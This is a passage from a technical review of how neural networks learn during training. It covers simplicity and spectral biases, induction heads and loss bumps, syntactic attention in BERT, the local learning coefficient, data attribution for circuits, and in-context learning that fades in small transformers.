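In text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, which measure how often a single token (unigram), a pair of neighboring tokens (bigram) or a longer sequence occurs. Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are the moments (means, correlations and their higher-order equivalents) of the vectors that encode the tokens, so the prediction for images has an exact counterpart for language.

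They generated text that matched only the unigram or only the bigram frequencies of the Pythia models' training data, then measured each checkpoint's loss on it. The loss on unigram text always reached its first low point before the loss on bigram text. These low points fell between steps 64 and 256, where the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so the timing is known only to within a factor of two, though the order is better established. For the smallest models, which have ten training runs with different random seeds, the seed had very little effect on the loss curves.

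After the low point, the loss rose until about step 1,000, as it had for images, and then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in the broad sense of better predictions later in a text. In the largest model, the loss on bigram text became lower at later positions only after step 8,000, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Testing only the finished model could therefore mislead, because good predictions on bigram text might come from frequencies stored early in training or from an ability to infer them from the text at hand.

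According to Biderman and colleagues, two later studies agree on the order. Michaelov and others (2025) found that language models' predictions correlate first with unigram, then bigram, then trigram probabilities, across model sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that models form a bigram subnetwork early in training, which is evidence about the mechanism as well as the predictions.

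N-grams miss relations between words that are not neighbors. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) rank interactions by how many tokens they involve, wherever those tokens appear. They generated copies of a Wikipedia text collection with a special attention network whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. With two layers, the network captures interactions among up to three tokens, and with three layers, among up to five.

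They trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing words in the real text, and tested it on the copies. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped improving on copies with only low-order interactions but kept falling on the copy with high-order interactions. The published curves average five runs, again from the same initial weights.

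A smaller experiment links this order to the theory of attention. Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their special network on artificial sequences that contained only four-token interactions. The loss first leveled off at the value for the best two-token approximation, then at the value for the best three-token approximation. The layers changed in order from last to first. In a two-layer version, the first layer's gradient contains the weights of both layers as factors, so only the second layer learns if all the weights start at exactly zero. If they start small, the first layer barely changes until the second has grown, much as the early steps of an induction circuit are learned after the later ones.

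All these results have a rival explanation. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may simply learn whatever occurs most often in the data, and that low-order patterns are frequent. The two explanations are hard to separate using ordinary text, because a three-word phrase can never occur more often than the two-word phrases inside it. A fairer test would compare a common three-word phrase with a rare pair of unrelated words.

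### Frequency and phase

Spectral bias is the prediction that networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. It concerns the function being learned rather than the statistics of the data. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Neil Rabinowitz reproduced this order with a target made of five sine waves of equal size. The network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest. If the order depended only on size, the network would have learned all five at the same time. In the theory of modular addition described earlier, the order does depend on size, so a network learns a fast wave with a large coefficient before a slow wave with a small one.

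Learning low-order statistics before higher-order ones is also different from learning low frequencies before high ones. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). For images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only higher-order statistics depend on the phases. Waves of every frequency have both an amplitude and a phase, so a network could learn amplitudes before phases without learning low frequencies first.

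In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell small image patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on normal patches and on mixed patches that combined the Fourier amplitudes of one material with the phases of the other. At first the network did equally well on both when mixed patches were labeled by the material that supplied their amplitudes, so it was ignoring the phases. Later it did worse on the mixed patches. These results are averages over eight runs with different initial weights.

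Ricci and colleagues also found that the statistics that distinguish the materials do not fully determine when learning starts. Natural images have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies. When they set all amplitudes to one, so that only phases distinguished the materials, learning started much later. When they instead gave both materials the amplitudes of one of them, learning started sooner, although the amplitudes still carried no information about which material was shown. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs behaved similarly.

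For a single neuron and inputs with equal amplitudes, they prove that the number of examples needed to learn from phases grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of inputs. For spectra like those of natural images, they conjecture that it grows almost in proportion to N. How soon a network uses a higher-order statistic therefore depends on the variance of the inputs that carry it, much as input variance can change the order in which a linear network learns its modes.

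### Meta-trained learners and OpenFold

Rabinowitz's main result is that a network can learn new problems without following the usual order. He trained an LSTM, a network that updates a memory after each input, on a long series of different linear regression problems. He then fixed its weights and gave it new problems, each with 20 examples. For comparison, he trained ordinary two-layer linear networks on one problem each.

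The ordinary networks took about 9 times as long to learn a singular mode when it was 50 times weaker, while the meta-trained LSTM took only 1.05 times as long. In the exact solution, the factor approaches 50 as the initial weights shrink to zero, so larger initial weights may be one reason the ordinary networks' factor was smaller. The LSTM architecture did not cause the modes to be learned together, since an LSTM trained on a single problem learned the strongest mode first. Bayesian inference with the correct prior learned all the modes together, as the meta-trained LSTM did.

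The meta-trained LSTM learns each new problem in context, without changing its weights, so this result does not refute the theory of gradient descent. Its earlier training prepared it for modes of the strengths that appeared there, and it failed to learn the full strength of a mode stronger than 95% of those in its training. The result still rules out a general law that neural networks learn the strongest structure first. The order in which a language model picks up patterns from its prompt is therefore poor evidence about the order in which training produced its abilities.

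The other case looks like an excellent match for the theory, but nobody has derived it mathematically. OpenFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and Biderman and colleagues report that it seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. Early checkpoints produce flattened structures close to the best lower-dimensional projections of the final prediction. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether any theory of simplicity bias covers this behavior and could have predicted it.

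This resembles a linear network, which also passes through the best approximations of rank 1, 2 and so on. But a linear network's modes are directions shared by all the data, while each protein has its own long and short axes. One could still test whether the size of the axes sets the order in which dimensions appear. If it does, the dimensions of an elongated protein should appear at clearly different times, while those of a nearly round one should appear together, as modes of similar strength do in a linear network.

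### What would single out saddle-to-saddle dynamics

We would expect many of these orders if training moved from saddle to saddle, but they are weak evidence for it because the same orders appear where that explanation does not apply. Refinetti and colleagues derived their order in a single neuron, which first used the difference between the class means, then the covariances, then higher-order statistics. A single neuron cannot gain effective units, and its decision boundary was a straight line throughout training. The order came from how the terms of the neuron's gradient depend on its weights as the weights grow.

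They also trained a ResNet18 that was pretrained on ImageNet. Its weights were large and strongly correlated at the start, so it did not begin near the saddle at zero, yet it used the statistics in the same order. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) counts near-zero initial weights among the impractical assumptions of much of the theory. Since the same order appeared without such weights, starting near the saddle at zero cannot fully explain it.

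To find out which account is right, one needs data on which they disagree:

| Account | Test case | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Order by statistics | Classes with a small difference in means and a large higher-order difference | The network uses the means first |
| Order by frequency | A target with a small slow wave and a large fast wave | The slow wave comes first |
| Order by singular value or coefficient | The same two waves | The fast wave comes first |
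| Order by occurrence | A rare word pair and a common three-word phrase made of other words | The phrase comes first |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | The same run repeated with smaller initial weights | Longer plateaus, with few effective units in use at each |

Only the last row tests saddle-to-saddle dynamics itself. At a plateau, the gradient should be close to zero, and a smaller network should be able to compute nearly the same function. Another check is to train with Muon, which makes all the modes grow together in linear networks. If an image network trained with Muon still used means before covariances, the growth of modes near a saddle would probably not be the cause of that order.

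Counting effective units is the difficult part. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure a similar quantity called effective width, the number of independent directions needed to approximate the activity of all the hidden neurons. They studied the kind of task introduced at the start of this section, in which the answer is the product of k out of D inputs. Once a network has found the relevant inputs, a width of order k is enough, however large D is. But to find them, under the paper's assumptions, the width multiplied by the number of examples must grow roughly as D^(k−1), so for k = 3 doubling D quadruples the product required.

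In experiments with k = 3 and between 5 and 11 inputs, the width summed over training grew approximately as D². The width at any moment depended strongly on the initial weights. In some successful runs it rose and then fell, but with small initial weights it hardly rose at all. Learning therefore doesn't require a temporary peak in complexity, and such a peak isn't evidence of saddles. The width estimates are upper bounds, and computing them requires listing every possible input. This is feasible for eleven binary inputs but not for photographs or text, which would require a different method.

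## Testing whether a circuit caused a drop in the loss

Checkpoints can show that a circuit formed while the loss was falling quickly, but this timing is only weak evidence that the circuit caused the fall. The question of cause first arose with induction heads in language models.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning (in their broad sense of better predictions later in a text) improved abruptly early in training. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Before the change, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats below. (Nats are the units of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A loss that is 0.4 nats lower corresponds to giving the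 correct token about 1.5 times the probability.)

Induction heads formed during a short period when the loss fell faster, which appears as a bump in the loss curve. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no such bump.

Olsson and colleagues give six lines of evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, and they rate the strength of each:

| Line of evidence | Small models (1 to 6 layers) | Full-scale models (up to 13 billion weights) |
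|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational, medium | Correlational, medium |
| Making induction heads easier to form shifts both | Interventional, medium | Interventional, weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal, mostly strong | No ablations |
| The same heads also translate and match abstract patterns | Not used | Plausibility only |
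| The heads' known computation should help later predictions | Mechanistic, strong that they help | Mechanistic, medium that they help |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | Not needed | Analogy |

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which were run only on models with at most six layers. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models that also have feed-forward layers, the ablations show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning but only suggest that they account for most of it, because attention and feed-forward layers can produce it together.

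The second line of evidence comes from changing the architecture. Each head in the modified models could mix the key of the current token with the key of the previous one, in a proportion set by training, so an induction head needed only one layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. These results also help rule out the training schedule as the cause. The small models' learning rate stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, during the transition, but the modified models had the same schedule and went through the transition at a different time. However, mixed keys make it easier to form any circuit that uses the previous token, so the experiment does not distinguish induction heads from other such circuits.

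Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed during the transition, using the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model got better at continuing names and phrases that had appeared before, but worse where a repeated word was followed by something new. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, the model gave "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than it had before the transition. An induction head should cause this error, whereas a general improvement in the model would not.

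The main rival explanation is a shared cause. At this point in training, the model may learn to use the output of one attention head as input to another. Induction heads need this ability, but so do many other circuits, and they could all appear together. Olsson and colleagues consider this most likely in large models, which have more heads available for other circuits. They also have only about 15 checkpoints per large model, so the coincidence in time is less surprising there.

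### A grid of evidence

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra compares such cases to a question about birds. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African species, lays eggs with markings that differ from bird to bird. The better-supported explanation is that the markings help the prinia recognize eggs that cuckoo finches have laid in its nest, although European scientists had assumed they were camouflage. Species that such parasites favor lay eggs with markings that are more distinctive to each bird than those of other nesting species. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs gradually lose these distinctive markings.

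Saphra sorts evidence by whether researchers observed a structure and a behavior together, looked for a correlation across many networks, or intervened. Each approach can use finished networks or follow networks through training, which gives six categories.

Her example is BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, so that one head might connect verbs with their subjects and another might connect verbs with their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether this syntactic attention matters for grammar. Together with two earlier studies of finished networks, their results fill five cells:

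| Kind of evidence | Finished networks | Over training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has syntactic heads and handles grammar well | Syntactic attention jumps, then grammar scores jump |
| Correlational | No significant correlation across 25 models | None reported |
| Causal | Removing syntactic heads does more damage than removing others | Promoting or suppressing syntactic attention moves or prevents the jump in grammar scores |

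To fill the empty cell, one could train many models and check whether those that develop syntactic attention earlier also improve at grammar earlier.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) divides the evidence differently from Saphra's grid and calls probing correlational. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Its success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. In Saphra's grid, a probe applied to one network is only observational. "Correlational" can therefore refer to a pattern inside one model or across many, and readers should check which meaning applies.

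### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention by taking each head's strongest connection from a word as a prediction of the word's grammatical parent. They used the most accurate head for each type of relation, and the score is the share of correct predictions. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, for instance because it has "himself" where the subject requires "themselves". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so chance is 0.5.

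In three runs with different random seeds, syntactic attention rose abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss began to fall steeply. It then leveled off as the loss kept falling and grammar scores jumped. The jumps in attention and grammar scores both remained when the researchers used continuous measures in place of accuracy, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved rather than by the number of steps. The jumps are therefore unlikely to have come from the scoring method or from a few unusually large steps.

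Yet across 25 finished BERT models, syntactic attention correlated with neither the loss nor the grammar scores. Saphra suggests that different random seeds may not change syntactic attention enough to affect behavior. There may also be a threshold above which more syntactic attention does not help. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, grammar scores jumped while it was still rising, which is consistent with a threshold. So when all the finished models have a structure, the lack of a correlation among them is weak evidence against a causal role.

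For the training interventions, they added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

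Promoting syntactic attention made both its rise and the jump in grammar scores come earlier, and continuously suppressing it prevented both. Whenever an intervention shifted the rise in syntactic attention, the jump in grammar scores still came after it. This is much better evidence that the jump in grammar scores depends on syntactic attention than the original coincidence in timing was.

The suppressed models scored 0.67, so they kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over guessing. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which calls syntactic attention necessary for developing grammatical capabilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

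Models trained with syntactic attention suppressed had a different sudden drop in the loss, at about 6,000 steps, and for a while they did better than normal models. They seem to have relied more on distant words than on local grammar. So although the steep fall near 20,000 steps in normal training depends on syntactic attention, a network without it can achieve part of the improvement in another way.

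Because the two strategies compete, Chen and colleagues tried suppressing syntactic attention only at the start of training. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once they removed the penalty, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. This small improvement was no longer significant in longer runs. The researchers had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss among the durations they tried, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The timing of the penalty had larger effects. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the alternative drop, and after much longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

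Grammatically related words are often close together, and models trained to suppress syntactic attention also attended less to nearby words in general, which complicates the causal claim. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A useful control would penalize attention to words that are equally near but grammatically unrelated. If grammar scores still jumped at the usual time, the case for syntactic attention itself would be stronger.

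### How coincidence misleads

Two circuits that share a component can appear together even if only one of them lowers the loss. Suppose both need a head that attends to the previous token. Once this head forms, both circuits can grow, and ablating the head will damage both. Finding out which circuit lowers the loss requires ablating the parts they do not share.

A circuit can also grow long before the loss falls noticeably. In the exact solution for a linear network, suppose a mode starts at strength 0.000001 and eventually reaches 1. Halfway to the time when it reaches 0.5, the mode has grown about a thousandfold, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. As with numerical rank, whether a measure detects this growth depends on its cut-off.

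Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found hidden growth of this kind in grokking, or delayed generalization, when they trained a small transformer on modular addition. They took the waves that the finished circuit used and removed them from the output at each checkpoint. This raised the training loss by a gradually increasing amount well before the loss on new pairs fell, so the circuit was already forming. The loss on new pairs fell sharply later, as the network lost the memorized answers that had interfered with the circuit. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, helped to remove those answers. A search limited to what appeared during the drop would have missed both the circuit's earlier growth and the removal of the memorized answers.

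Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) studied parity tasks, like the earlier one with eleven inputs. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. The gradient contains a weak signal about the relevant inputs from the start, and this signal gradually accumulates in the weights during the plateau, so training does not find those inputs by random guessing.

Conversely, many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* shows this with a mixture of parity tasks. Each example includes a label that indicates which task applies, and the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). The model has a built-in function for each task and learns only the function's strength, which is a product of two weights. Because each example belongs to one task, the tasks do not interfere, and each strength follows the same S-shaped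 curve as a mode in a linear network, with a growth rate proportional to the task's frequency.

With α = 0.6, the second task takes about 3 times as long to learn as the first, and the tenth takes about 40 times as long. If there are very many tasks, the first accounts for about 44% of the initial loss and the tenth for about 1%. Later gains therefore hardly show in the total loss, although each task's curve rises just as abruptly when plotted against the logarithm of time. The total loss approaches a power law in time with exponent −α/(α+1), which is −0.375 here.

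The paper tested the model against an ordinary two-layer network with five tasks. Such a network must first learn which of 32 inputs matter, so the researchers fitted one constant for this delay on a network with a single task. With that constant, the formula predicted when the network would learn the five tasks. This tests the timing across tasks well, but fitting the delay doesn't explain how the network learns which inputs matter.

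For a real language model, no one has a list of tasks in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti and colleagues look for tasks by splitting changes in the loss along different directions in weight space, then grouping tokens whose loss changes in similar ways along a given direction. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The group's loss along one direction fell suddenly, though its ordinary loss curve was smooth.

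Separating the loss by type of example is therefore not always enough. Moving the weights in one direction can lower the loss on a group of examples while moving them in another raises it, so the group's total loss may look smooth. A single direction can also affect groups differently. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun changed in the opposite way to the loss on similar-looking phrases such as list items. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves instead, they found sudden improvements only very early in training. A sudden improvement along a direction still does not identify a circuit, because moving along a single direction can change weights in many components.

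### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is another way to find stages of training that are not visible in the loss. It measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, the weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks as ε shrinks. The LLC is the power of ε that this volume roughly follows, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

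Three loss functions of two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrate it:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Shrinkage of the volume when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 100 times |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10 times |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | About 3 times |

In the second case, w₂ can change freely, and in the third, w₁ is also less constrained. A lower LLC means more combinations of weights work almost equally well. The LLC can change while the loss stays constant, for example when a network replaces one way of solving a task with another that is equally accurate but doesn't need the weights to be as precise.

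Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint, add noise to gradient descent while pulling the weights back towards the checkpoint, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the noisy weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls the amount of noise, with a larger β giving less noise. For an ordinary minimum with d weights and curvature in every direction, this gives d/2, as it should.

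Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024) computed the LLC throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. They divided training into stages at points where the LLC curve leveled off or turned, then used other measurements to identify what the model learned in each. The model first learned the frequencies of word pairs and then of longer sequences. Next it formed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads.

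A change in the LLC during training is observational evidence. It shows that the geometry around the weights has changed and helps researchers choose which checkpoints to examine more closely, but it does not identify the circuit responsible. The estimates also depend on the settings of the noisy training. In addition, the definition of the LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum, and checkpoints from the middle of a run usually are not.

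### Tracing a circuit to its training examples

The BERT study intervened on attention directly. One can also intervene on the training data, which requires knowing which examples promote a circuit. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate this with influence functions, which predict how a result would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The result is usually the model's loss on a test example, but they use a score for one attention head instead and consider only that head's weights.

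They applied the method to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, using all the training data from the period when the heads formed. The examples with the greatest influence on induction heads were often highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings that repeat a few letters. In the smallest model, the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

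An influence score is only a prediction, so Chen, Luo and Pan tested it by retraining the models. When they removed the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The altered and unaltered models eventually reached similar scores, so these examples affect how quickly the heads form more than whether they form.

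The influential examples were spread evenly over training, not concentrated just before the heads appeared. Examples from earlier or later periods also worked when the researchers moved them into the critical window. The heads kept developing when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples in that window. These results fit the reduced models of induction heads, in which the loss drops abruptly although the data never change.

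The same changes to the data also affected in-context learning, which improved when induction heads strengthened and worsened when they weakened. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed, though they say that hidden confounders remain possible. It is causal evidence for the effect of the data, but repetitive text could also train other components that use the context. To separate these effects, one could ablate the induction heads at matching checkpoints of the altered and unaltered runs. If the difference in in-context learning disappeared, the heads would probably account for it.

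The researchers also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the intervention in all four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than the largest model's own, which suggests that repetition matters more than any particular content. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the researchers only inspected the influential examples, without retraining.

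These claims also depend on what stays fixed between runs. Biderman and colleagues distinguish an example's average effect across runs with reshuffled data from its effect in one particular run. The two can differ because later examples tend to have more influence on the finished model. The retraining experiments kept Pythia's original data order and random seeds, so they mainly address the effect in one particular run.

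### Ranking the tests

The tests below run from weakest to strongest as evidence that a circuit caused a drop in the loss. Ablation ranks below training interventions because a network that suddenly loses a component has had no chance to learn without it. The order assumes that researchers carry out each test well, since a careful ablation is stronger evidence than a training intervention with large side effects.

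| Test | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the dates of the circuit and the drop in one run | The circuit appeared only after the drop | Chance, a shared cause, or growth that began much earlier |
| 2. Repeat with other seeds, data and training schedules, and frequent checkpoints | Chance, or a scheduled change in training | A shared cause |
| 3. Split the loss into predictions the circuit should improve, worsen or leave alone | The drop came from unrelated predictions | Another circuit with similar effects |
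| 4. Ablate the circuit at checkpoints before, during and after the drop | The circuit was present but made no difference | Damage to other components that share its parts |
| 5. Remove or repeat examples that promote the circuit, with random examples as a control | The timing does not depend on these examples | The examples also train other components |
| 6. Promote, delay or block the circuit itself during training, with a matched control | A shared cause that the intervention leaves unchanged | Side effects that the control does not reproduce |

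Ablating a circuit and blocking it from forming can give different results, and both can be correct. Suppose that removing a circuit just after the drop returns the loss to its old level, but a network prevented from forming the circuit reaches the same low loss using a different mechanism. The circuit then caused the drop in the original run, although the task did not require it.

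## Checking whether a circuit survives training

A circuit can cause a drop in the loss and still be missing from the finished network. The best-studied cases are small transformers that learn to solve a task from the context and later lose this ability, even though the data and the training objective stay the same.

### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* uses a task that a network can solve in two ways. Each input contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network has to predict. Three of the eight images show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy the label of a match, which is in-context learning (ICL). Every character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorize the labels instead, which is in-weights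 learning (IWL).

Each strategy has its own test. The ICL test uses familiar characters but labels them 0 or 1 at random in every sequence, so memorized labels are useless and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The IWL test keeps the usual labels, but no image in the context matches the last one, so there is nothing to copy.

A 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters first became good at the in-context learning (ICL) test and then gradually got worse, while its accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling, so watching the loss alone would not have revealed the change. ICL declined even though it was enough to solve the task, since every training sequence contained a match.

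Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained networks in the same setting in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL had peaked. The later runs lasted up to 50 million steps. In the shorter runs, ICL faded only when some training sequences contained no match, so it seemed that ICL would last whenever it was enough to solve the task.

ICL also faded in networks of other depths and on inputs built from a language model's token vectors, though each setting had only two random seeds. Training on more characters made ICL stronger and slowed its decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others had the same effects, but ICL never appeared when the imbalance was extreme. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, unless the penalty was too strong. ICL could still have been declining very slowly, since a finite training run can't show that an ability is permanent.

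The same paper suggests that ICL eventually gives way to memorization because softmax attention always gives some weight to the wrong labels. Copying from the context is therefore never perfectly precise, while recalling memorized labels can be. The paper also presents evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network. ICL lasted longer in wider networks, but extra width did not consistently help when the data allowed only ICL, so width seems to help by reducing the competition. None of this explains why ICL appears first if the network does not keep it.

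### Two strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers, small enough to analyze in detail. Each sequence contained two labeled images of characters, followed by a third to label. The network eventually learned a mixed strategy, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it could use this memory only to choose between the labels in the context. When tested on pure in-weights learning, with the correct label missing from the context, it scored barely above chance.

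Another test, Flip, swaps the labels of the two context images. A network using ICL gives the swapped label and scores 100%, while one using CIWL gives the memorized label and scores 0%. The network's score during training peaked once ICL had formed and later fell to zero. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used a changing mix of both strategies.

The two strategies use almost the same second layer, whose heads find the right label and copy it to the output, but the first layer changes. During the ICL phase, its heads attend from each label to the image before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not verify directly, that these heads then supply a typical representation of the character that belongs to the label, which the second layer can match to the last image as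 before.

They did verify that the first layer drives the switch. When they replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, the checkpoint's behavior hardly changed, except in the initial plateau. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint's weights, the network kept behaving as it did at that checkpoint.

Sharing a layer could explain why ICL appears at all, and three experiments tested this:

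- **ICL-only data:** They reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that memorizing them was useless. The network got stuck on a long plateau. With the final second layer from the standard run already in place, it learned ICL quickly.
- **A second layer that had never taken part in ICL:** They trained a network on data that allowed only CIWL and reused its second layer. ICL could form if the layer came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training, but not if it came from earlier or later.
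- **CIWL first:** They moved checkpoints from the CIWL-only run to the standard data. ICL appeared temporarily in the early checkpoints and never in the late ones.

ICL thus forms more easily when it is not the only strategy that works, provided that its rival is still incomplete. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and describe it with a small model. It has four vectors, a, b, c and d, with target values marked by stars:

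Loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. E₁ is the error of ICL, and E₂ is the error of CIWL. Both errors include b and c, which stand for the second layer, while a and d stand for the two possible roles of the first layer. The last term penalizes the first layer for having both roles at once.

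In the simulation, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes CIWL slower to learn. ICL therefore forms first and brings E₁ close to zero. The first part of the loss is then μE₂, which is still above zero, so d keeps growing. The pressure that holds a in place is proportional to E₂, so it weakens as CIWL improves, while the penalty pushes a towards zero. Eventually both a and the loss reach zero. If μ is zero, ICL can reach zero loss by itself, so training stops there.

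The model assumes the speeds, the competition and the final preference for CIWL, so it shows only that these ingredients are sufficient. In the model, CIWL also gets slightly worse briefly while ICL forms, an effect nobody had deliberately built in. Singh and colleagues then found a similar dip in the real transformer.

The model also implied that ICL might last if it were as accurate as CIWL. Matching is harder for ICL because the context normally shows a different drawing of the character. When Singh and colleagues put the same drawing in the context, ICL persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

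### A changing balance between loss and complexity

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain a similar change without referring to shared parts. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next value from up to 15 noisy examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients. Each training sequence followed one of M fixed rules. The network could memorize these rules and average them, weighted by how well each fit the examples. It could also use ridge regression, a version of least squares that favors small coefficients and also works for new rules. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on the training rules, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows.

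With only a few rules, the network went straight to memorization. With 16 to 128 rules, it approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so its loss on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 or more, it approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Their explanation comes from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the solution with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ × log n

is more probable. Here λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity used earlier to find hidden stages of training. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but less accurate solution can lead at first and lose later. For example, suppose that memorization has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a λ that is 20 higher. Ridge regression is then preferred up to about 20,000 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the change comes at about 43,000.

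The measurements mostly fit. As M grew, the difference in loss shrank, and the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose above that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the temporary phase began. But this complexity stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect.

A bigger problem is that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues use the formula as an analogy, with training time in place of n, and say the actual principle is still unknown. The formula also implies that networks should eventually memorize any finite number of rules, but those trained on 362 or more never moved away from ridge regression. They may not have trained for long enough, or may have lacked the capacity to memorize so many rules. The study mainly compares predictions, so it does not identify the circuits that implement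 either solution.

### Algorithms that compete

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a competition between four algorithms. The paper's transformer learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Two of the algorithms retrieve the stored chains that best resemble the context, and the other two infer the probabilities from the context alone. Each kind has one version that uses the frequencies of single states and one that uses the frequencies of pairs of consecutive states.

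At each checkpoint, they approximated the network's predictions by a weighted average of the four algorithms. They fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, yet these weights predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including when it would get worse. With 64 chains, the network learned to infer probabilities from pairs, which works as well on new chains as on the training chains. After about 1,000 steps, retrieval based on pairs slowly took over because it was more accurate on the training chains.

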